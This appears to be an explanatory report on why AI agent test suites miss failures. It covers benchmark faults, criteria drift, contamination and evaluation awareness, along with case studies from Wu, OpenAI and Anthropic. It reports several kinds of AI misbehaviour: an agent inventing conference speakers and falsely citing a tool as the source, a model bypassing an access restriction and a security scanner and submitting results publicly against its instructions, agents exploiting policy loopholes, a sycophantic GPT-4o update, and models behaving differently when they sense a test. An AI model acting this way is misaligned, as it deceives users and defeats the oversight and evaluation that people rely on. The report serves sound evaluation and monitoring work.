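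Even a rough figure helps a team decide whether to keep reading traces. Husain and Shankar advise continuing until no new types of failure appear, but a short run without any may be luck. If 30 of the last 200 failures were each the only one of their type, the team should expect more new types. If only two were, it can expect a new type about once in 100 failures, although that one could still be serious.

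### Deciding what counts as a failure

All these estimates depend on people recognising a failure when they see one. Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used language models in their work, and found that people often settle their criteria only while looking at outputs. The standard task used a prompt for picking out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool the researchers built, to choose criteria and mark outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then searched for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

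As the participants graded more outputs, their criteria changed, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new types of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For instance, two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

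Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes dropped the symbol, writing "Nike" for "#Nike", and had to reconsider the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Of two others, one wanted Nike left out entirely if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second preference.

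The study had only nine participants, working on an unfamiliar task with no agent involved, so it can't establish how common criteria drift is among agent teams. Participants might have been surer about their own products. There is also evidence in the study that people can write a good part of the list beforehand. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well a language model's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. But one of the two who graded outputs before choosing criteria found rules that did not appear in the prompt, and another participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

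Agents act as well as write, so people have to decide what they think of more kinds of behavior. Suppose the refund agent offers an annoyed customer an unrequested $10 voucher. If the shop has no rule about vouchers, the team may not consider whether the agent should offer them until it sees the offer in a trace. It could decide that this is good service, then change its mind when customers learn to complain to get vouchers. The identity check is different because the shop had that rule from the start.

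A developer at Sentry, which sells monitoring software, describes a failure between these two cases in *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026). The developer had built an agent to help people plan a conference visit. Asked about famous speakers, the agent replied that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named a "founder of Stability AI" who doesn't exist. Its only data tool for that question, `getTracks`, returned the conference's themes but no speakers. When the developer asked where the names had come from, the agent claimed that `getTracks` had supplied them.

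The trace showed that a tool had run, so the answer looked well founded until the developer opened the tool's result. A simple code check could have caught the invention by comparing every name in the answer with the speaker database. The developer wrote this check only afterwards and argues that nobody adds one on the first day.

The agent made one call to one tool, so the number of possible paths had little to do with this failure. A tester could have reproduced it with a single question, but nobody had thought to ask that question and check the names. The developer accepts that a team can prepare for this type of failure, even if it cannot predict the exact wording. The team can list the few jobs it designed the agent to do, then add questions whose answers are not in the agent's data. The shop could ask its refund agent about a loyalty scheme that doesn't exist and check that it doesn't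 invent the terms. But the shop would base that list on its own design, so the list would probably not include a change in how the payment provider handles gift cards.

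## Why does a good suite stop being informative?

Even a well-made suite tends to become less informative with time. As an agent improves, it eventually passes nearly every task, and a larger share of its remaining failures come from mistakes in the tests. Tests that require particular steps stop working when the agent completes the task in a different way. Users, tools and documents change while the tasks stay the same. A model that recognises that it is being tested may also behave better than it would with a customer. Maintenance can fix only some of these problems.

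### Saturation

A suite is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. Anthropic explains that such a suite still detects regressions but can no longer show improvement. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks, came close to this point. Each task gives an agent a reported problem from an open-source Python project, and the grader runs the project's tests on the agent's code. Scores rose from 30–40% to over 80% in about a year, according to Anthropic. Progress then slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

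Gains near the top of the scale are also hard to measure. An agent whose pass rate rises from 50% to 75% has halved its failures. A team needs about 55 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that change, by the formula used earlier for A/B tests. Going from 98% to 99% also halves the failures, but detecting it takes about 2,300 runs of each version.

Harder tasks solve the problem for a while. CORE-Bench, a test of scientific work, reserved a second set of tasks for use once an agent passed 80% on the first. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder alternative to SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

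Saturation is less of a problem for the shop, which mainly wants its refund agent to keep handling refunds correctly. It becomes a problem if the shop uses the same suite to choose between models, as the code-review company Qodo found.

### Faulty tasks and graders

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% about a week later. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to both corrected grading and a less restrictive harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's own team, separates the two effects. Replacing the team's standard harness with Claude Code raised the score by 36 points, to 78%. The team then checked the remaining failures by hand and found faulty tasks and graders. Marking eight tasks as correct and removing one that nobody could reproduce any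 more added the other 17 points.

The original harness also ranked Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 51%, above the newer Opus 4.5. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 was far ahead. The team doesn't know why, but suggests that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may have held back a stronger one.

One of the grading faults came from a reasonable attempt to allow for small variations. The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall. The standard formula for three runs is:

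mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results. If all three are identical, s is zero and the interval has no width, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991….

These faults were much harder to see when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored only about 20%. In a hypothetical suite of 100 tasks, 5 of which reject correct answers, an agent that solves 19 of the 95 sound tasks fails 81 in all, and faulty tests cause only 5 of those failures (6%). A better agent that solves 93 of the sound tasks fails 7, and faulty tests cause 5 of those failures.

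OpenAI found similar faults on a larger scale. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 existing problems and keeping 500. Its 2026 audit found many faults the review had missed, so it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
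|---|---|---|
| Size of the set | 500 tasks | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement; separately, five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged faulty | At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 200 in the agent-assisted review; 249 in the engineers' review |
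| Share of the whole set | About 16%, if all the other tasks are sound | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Neither audit used a random sample. In the first, OpenAI examined problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests were most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. The second audit's estimate of about 30% covers the whole public set but leaves out any faults that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of every task, which classed 15–24% of them as unsolvable. That range is lower partly because it includes only tasks that are too hard to pass, while OpenAI also counted some that are too easy.

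In SWE-bench Verified, the most common fault was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail for using a different name. Other tests checked for work that the agent had no reason to do, as in one task where the description covered one bug but the tests covered three. SWE-bench Pro also had tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the set according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

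Faults can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. If all 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review rejected had been impossible, no agent could have scored above about 73% on SWE-bench Pro, yet the best reached 80.3%. Agents must have passed some of the broken tasks, whether because the tests were weak, the agents guessed the missing details, or the solutions were in the model's training data.

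The last of these is called contamination, and OpenAI found clear signs of it in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and in its recorded reasoning, the model linked that parameter to the right version of the software. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, all three could reproduce details of some problems or solutions word for word. A company's private suite is less exposed, but Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage in internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

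A team can find and repair faulty tests. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task to prove that an agent can pass it, and treating a 0% pass rate over many trials as a likely sign of a broken task. Even careful checking misses some faults, as the three-expert review of SWE-bench Verified shows. After a repair, earlier and later scores are no longer comparable unless the team can run the old agent again.

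### Tests that prescribe a path

The flight booking that Opus 4.5 "failed" on τ²-bench is less clear-cut than Anthropic's guide suggests. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the agent had to refuse them to pass. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, which describes its tests and behaviour, Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. It could cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the customer to a cabin class that allowed changes and then change the flight.

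The system card says that using the loopholes conflicted with the policy's apparent intent, and an airline that wanted to prevent these booking changes would probably agree with the grader. The policy's wording was at least as much at fault as the test. When Anthropic stated explicitly that the agent must not change these bookings by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes.

The faulty tasks also hid a difference between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other errors, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Cao and colleagues found related problems in the earlier τ-bench, where some tasks left out legitimate alternatives. In some cases, a grader that read the conversation accepted the alternative, while another grader rejected it because the database had changed.

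Tests that require particular tool calls are even more fragile. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's own agent, describes a suite whose only objective check is whether the agent called certain tools. These are the tests at risk in Hylak's hypothetical case of a team that changes its harness and loses 80% of its tests.

Anthropic's remedy of grading the result instead makes tests last longer but can hide a forbidden step, as with the missing identity check. It can also change which model scores higher. When Cao and colleagues graded agents in a simulated shop by outcome, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61%. When they also required the agents to follow procedure and serve the customer properly, Kimi led by 27% to 16%.

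A team can largely avoid both problems by grading the outcome and adding checks only for compulsory steps. If the shop then renamed `verify_identity`, the team would need to update only one check. Maintenance therefore fixes most of this fault, but only for rules somebody has thought of.

### Drift

Drift is the growing gap between a suite and the use it is meant to represent. Users, documents, tools and models change while the suite's tasks stay the same. The gift-card fault arose this way, after a change at the payment provider.

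A change in what customers ask for can have the same effect without any change to the agent or its tools. Say the refund agent handles 98% of credit-card refunds correctly but only 80% of gift-card refunds. If gift cards make up 5% of both the suite and real requests, the agent's expected score and its live success rate are the same:

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%

After Christmas, gift cards rise to 30% of requests. The live success rate falls to 92.6%, but the suite still gives 97.1%.

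The task that the team removed from CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, had become impossible because it required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The team also notes that tasks on the open web become harder as more sites add CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors.

The model being tested can also change, even under the same name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The resulting score may reflect a different model from the one the tester chose.

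It is hard to keep a test environment both stable and up to date. *Building an internal agent* describes giving every tool a mock version, which returns fixed or locally generated data during tests. This makes runs easier to compare, but the mock version won't show that the real tool has changed. A test that uses the live tool may reveal the change, but a lower score could then be caused by the tool rather than the agent.

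Regular updates correct drift that somebody has noticed, and Anthropic lists this upkeep as a drawback of automated tests. But a fixed suite contains no information about what has changed since its author wrote it, so the team has to learn that from live traces, complaints or a supplier's announcement. Adding recent conversations every week or month shortens the delay, but the suite will always be somewhat behind.

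### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They then calculate the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher "test" score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

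Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked best and used the share of "test" answers as the score. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

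The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the transcripts and questions differ. Li and colleagues also found that all the models they compared rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models, so part of any score depends on which model's conversations the researchers used. And they measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked. In normal use nobody asks, so the model may not make that judgement.

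Some models say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined internally distinguished tests from real use. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would not be reliable.

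Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it would with real users. This shows the effect is possible, but the researchers had deliberately trained the model to show it. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. Yet Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing a model's internal representation of being in a test changed its behaviour on safety tests.

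If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the suite will make it look safer than it is. Imagine that the refund agent skips the identity check in 2% of conversations it believes are real, but in only 0.5% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its failure rate on the suite will be:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

With real customers, the rate would be 2%, provided the agent doesn't mistake them for testers. Running the suite more often would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in testing, which is lower. The upper bound a team calculates from clean runs would be too low for the same reason.

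Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. The model might act badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities. But tests of good conduct have an obvious right answer, so a model that recognises one has a strong hint about what the grader wants.

A team can reduce the problem by replacing artificial details with realistic ones, keeping its tasks out of public training data, and measuring how easily models recognise them, as Li and colleagues recommend. A fixed suite is at a disadvantage because developers reuse the same tasks, and public ones may have been in a model's training data. New tasks avoid this, but a model may still recognise them as tests from other differences from real use that their author overlooked.

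## Which failures have passed the tests and reached users?

Most public accounts of failures that got past the tests come from the people who ran the system. They include one developer's record of a personal assistant and reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on their own models. The accounts cover only faults that somebody found and the writers chose to publish, so they can't show how often tests miss a fault. They do show what the tests covered and, in most cases, who noticed the problem and how long that took.

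### One assistant, 22 silent incidents

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) contains the longest list of cases. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord. It has been live since March 2026 and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest. It had 4,286 unit tests, each of which checks a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which run automatically every day to confirm that the system still follows its written rules. Because these tests and checks mostly cover code and configuration rather than grade an agent on prepared tasks, the study is evidence about automatic checks in general more than about fixed suites for agents.

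Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In roughly 70% of cases, a person found the fault by looking at the assistant's output as a user would, noticing for example that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu eventually set aside 30 minutes a week for this kind of review, with no coding allowed, and it continued to find more faults than the automatic checks did.

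Wu sorted the incidents into five classes according to how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring script stopped at a character it could not process and stayed down for 7 days |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it in a fourth; the test files followed the same wrong assumption |
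| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert that reached Wu read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | The assistant reported a "platform crisis" that did not exist |
| Missed operational step, or a diagnostic tool that could not see the fault | 8 | A new job passed its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous class of failure and the only one specific to language models. The "platform crisis" began with a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to the language model, and the server returned an error message. The job's logging function wrote that message to the same channel as the job's results, so the next step stored a series of "Bad JSON" errors as themes. A language model used to find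 connections between these themes then wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent this to the user as a routine digest.

Each component had worked as designed, so no component's test failed. The most important repair was a single redirection in the code, which sent log messages to the separate error channel. A test for this fault is also easy to write in hindsight. It would give the model a batch of error messages and require it to report that it found no themes. But to write that test beforehand, somebody would have had to imagine error messages arriving in place of notes.

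In the 13-hour incident, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file that looked like scratch space. The surrounding software reserved that file for a status check, and any text in it caused the model to answer with a short acknowledgement. Another component removed these acknowledgements before sending messages, so the user received no replies. The 60-day incident was a failing backup. The operating system had denied both the scheduled jobs and the tools Wu was using to investigate access to the external drive. Those tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.

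Wu then audited the first 15 incidents. The existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. Twelve involved something that no existing check covered. The audit found that checks added afterwards would fully or largely block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

The zero partly reflects how the incidents were selected, because a fault caught by an earlier check would usually not have become a silent incident to audit. Wu makes the same point about the unit tests, which found almost none of the 22 because any fault they caught never entered the collection. The study therefore can't measure what share of all faults the tests caught, but it does show that a system can pass thousands of tests and still fail undetected for weeks.

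The 87% is an assessment of the new checks, not a count of repeat failures they stopped. There is some direct evidence that such checks help. Two days after Wu repaired a missing import in one script, an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. The records show no recurrence wherever Wu had turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, though the study covered only eight weeks.

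The study is also limited to one system and one human operator, who Wu acknowledges may be unusually attentive. Wu and the AI model Claude classified the incidents together, with no independent annotators. Claude also co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the underlying records, so others can check the counts.

The study also omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest silence may have been well over 60 days. The follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), reports one that lasted about five months. Two jobs meant to save material to the assistant's knowledge base used options that the saving program did not recognise. The program discarded the material, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, and reported success. It did this 327 times, and the notes went into the search index and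 the weekly review. Wu found them in September 2026 while checking something else, when a count that should have been positive was zero.

The follow-up describes Wu's attempt to automate reading the assistant's output. Of the 24 incidents Wu labelled for this purpose, 16 had left no faulty text for a program to read. A person can still notice some of these when an expected message doesn't arrive.

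### OpenAI's long-running model

Wu's assistant mostly failed in the software around the model, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected behaviour from a model itself. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. When OpenAI gave it to a limited group of internal users under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured.

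In one case, during an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting around a restriction on outside access. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from something it was not supposed to reach. The model found a way past the scanner and told the user what it was doing.

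Earlier models had clean results partly because they gave up when they met such restrictions. The new model persisted, and a test that ended after ten minutes would not have shown what it did in an hour.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, because it had found that its models got worse at this as a run went on. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the trajectory (the whole sequence of actions) and can pause the session and alert the user.

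The refund agent shows why a monitor should examine the whole sequence of calls. Its instructions allow refunds up to $100. Suppose a customer wants $240 back, and the agent issues three refunds of $80. A check on each call to `issue_refund` would approve all three, since none exceeds the limit. A monitor that examines the three calls together can detect that the agent has got around the rule. The shop could also check the total refunded per order, but only if it had thought of split refunds. OpenAI's monitor checks more generally for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary.

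To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and that it judged all the misses low-severity, but it gives no counts. The model may not repeat an action when the situation is replayed, so when a failure doesn't recur, the reason is unclear. One of these misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

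OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. The first version of the monitor interrupted users too often, and the company was still adjusting it. The monitored trial also gave the company material for a better test suite. OpenAI concludes that no fixed suite can anticipate every behaviour, though it still calls testing before release essential. It says that better results on the new evaluations went with safer behaviour in real use, but again gives no figures.

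OpenAI does not say who first noticed the problems or how long they had gone on. Its account also covers only a small internal trial, so fewer people were exposed than would have been in a public release.

### A GPT-4o update that users liked

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT is a chat product rather than a full agent, but OpenAI had put the update through the same kinds of tests that agent developers use. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

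OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the update's launch. The company ran prepared tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, along with safety evaluations. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and then a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The prepared tests generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

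OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This failure was foreseeable. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. A fixed suite that included one could probably have caught the change.

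The A/B test, which companies often recommend as a remedy for the limits of fixed suites, did no better. Among other things, it measured how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI had also added those clicks to the signals it used to train the updated model. OpenAI believes this feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained partly to win approval would do well in a test that measured approval. Similarly, if the refund agent paid every claim, the share of frustrated customers would fall, and a team that watched only that signal would think the agent had improved.

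The expert testers' impressions were the best warning before launch, but they were vague, and OpenAI does not say how often similar impressions had proved wrong. The company has since said it will let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback.

### Anthropic's two quality investigations

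Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that made Claude worse without stopping it from working. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the software around the model, which affected Claude Code and two related products.

| Fault | When it was live | Effect |
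|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5, 2025; Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and completed it on most platforms by September 16 | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and for 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
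| A compiler bug affected the choice of words | From late August 2025 to September 4 or 12, depending on the model | The model sometimes lost the most probable next word |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Users found it less intelligent |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | It became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction limited the length of its messages | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Worse code; a 3% drop on one evaluation |

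In both years, users noticed the problems first. They began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

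Before that, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and had released changes to a small group of users first. It says its evaluations did not capture the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a faulty line of code may notice and fix it, and so still pass the task. The user waits longer, but a grader that checks only the final code misses the mistake.

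The routing fault probably also went unnoticed because it affected only a small share of requests. Suppose Claude normally passes 90% of a set of tasks, but only 60% when a request reaches the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.24 points, to 89.76%. A team would need about 250,000 runs before the change and as many after it for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, by the formula used earlier for A/B tests. If 16% were misrouted, the score would fall to 85.2%, and about 740 runs before and 740 after would be enough.

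Some users could notice the problem more easily than that calculation suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. These users would have seen the full fall from 90% to 60%, which about 30 runs each could reveal. Others saw no change, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially if the user had not reported them.

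More tests would have helped only if they had gone through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems, developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. The character check is a regression test for a known fault, while continuous evaluation could also reveal new faults that lower the score enough.

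The three faults of 2026 reached users for different reasons. In one case, Anthropic's evaluations had shown that less reasoning made Claude Code slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic thought users would welcome the trade-off, but they preferred the more capable version.

Claude Code deleted its old reasoning because of a bug in a change meant to save time and money. It was supposed to clear that reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it did so at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made its earlier choices as it continued to work. The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To catch the bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also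 made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most of the sessions that staff could have used to find it. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Tests did find the third fault, but only after release. Anthropic had told Claude Code to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the evaluations the company had chosen. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limits. The original tests were too narrow to catch the fault, but a larger fixed suite found it. Anthropic now says it will run a broad suite for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and will gradually release any change that might make the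 agent less capable.

Both reports are Anthropic's own accounts of its mistakes, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But Anthropic says user reports made it possible to identify the faults, and it had little to gain from overstating its users' role.

### Failures in benchmarks and failures in use

Researchers have studied agent failures mostly in benchmark runs, which provide far more examples than companies publish. The best-known list is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). MAST covers systems in which several agents work together, such as a planner that gives tasks to a programmer and a tester. The researchers read about 150 traces closely and identified 14 types of failure. In the current version of the study, they then used a language model to label the full set of 1,642 traces, from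 seven systems, with these types.

The 14 types fall into three groups. Specification issues include repeating a step and not knowing when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring what another agent said. Task verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

In the first round, three annotators labelled the same five traces using an early version of these types. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote, merged and split the definitions, they reached 0.88. Like the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study of grading, they needed to see examples before they could settle their criteria.

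Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that does not achieve the task's objective. In the systems whose results they report, between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed. Those rates come from older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3, and from different benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about current agents. On a benchmark, researchers can tell when a run has failed by this definition, and they then read the trace to find out why. In the live systems Wu describes, failures went unnoticed for up to two months, and Wu estimates that noticing one typically took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

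The two kinds of study also cover different parts of a system. MAST describes what agents do and say to each other during a task, while many of the faults in Wu's study lay between programs, or between the code and the schedule that was supposed to run it. A job that never starts leaves no trace to classify. In the case of Anthropic's routing error, the trace might show a poor answer but not the server that produced it.

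Benchmark runs can also contain silent failures, which can be found by checking more than the benchmark's own grader does. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, write or repair code on tasks with known security risks. They ran a security scanner on the results and reviewed suspicious ones by hand. Of 1,030 runs, 170 (about 17%) produced code that passed the functional checks but still contained a vulnerability. In one, the agent limited the length of an input but kept the unsafe command that used it, and the code passed because the tests used only harmless input. In the confirmed cases, agents assigned to review the code had not stopped the faults either. The 17% does not apply to agents in general, because the study used a small, older model and chose tasks with security risks.

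*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs included every broad and narrower category and about 81% of the detailed types. A sample of 500 runs included 95% of the detailed types, and a sample of 2,000 included 99%. This supports the practice of reading 50 or 100 traces to learn the main ways an agent fails. But the samples came only from runs already known to have failed, so these figures don't apply to silent failures.

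## How can unexpected problems be found before release?

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and Anthropic's tests missed a bug that appeared only after a coding session had sat idle for an hour. A team can look for such problems before release without predicting them. The team runs the new model or agent through many realistic situations, taken from old conversations or generated by another model, and examines how it behaves. A person or a program still has to recognise the fault in the results. It is hard to measure how well they do this, and most published figures concern known faults.

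### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next response.
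3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the team has not recorded before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list. A language model then grades the responses for each behaviour on the list, and the share that show a behaviour is the forecast for it.
5. After release, the same graders assess real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the real rates with its forecasts.

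Only the automated audit can discover a new behaviour. The graders measure behaviours that already have a name.

The shop could do the same with its refund agent. It might take 20,000 of last month's conversations, cut each one off right after a customer request, and let the new version reply. The shop already requires an identity check before a refund, so a grader could count the refunds issued without one. The audit might also find something the shop had not thought about, such as the agent starting to offer $10 vouchers to customers who complain.

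But this replay would miss the gift-card fault if the conversations dated from before the payment provider's change, because the simulated `issue_refund` would still report that the shop had paid. Replay can show the effects of a new model, but not those of a supplier's later changes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content or unsafe response, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

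| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
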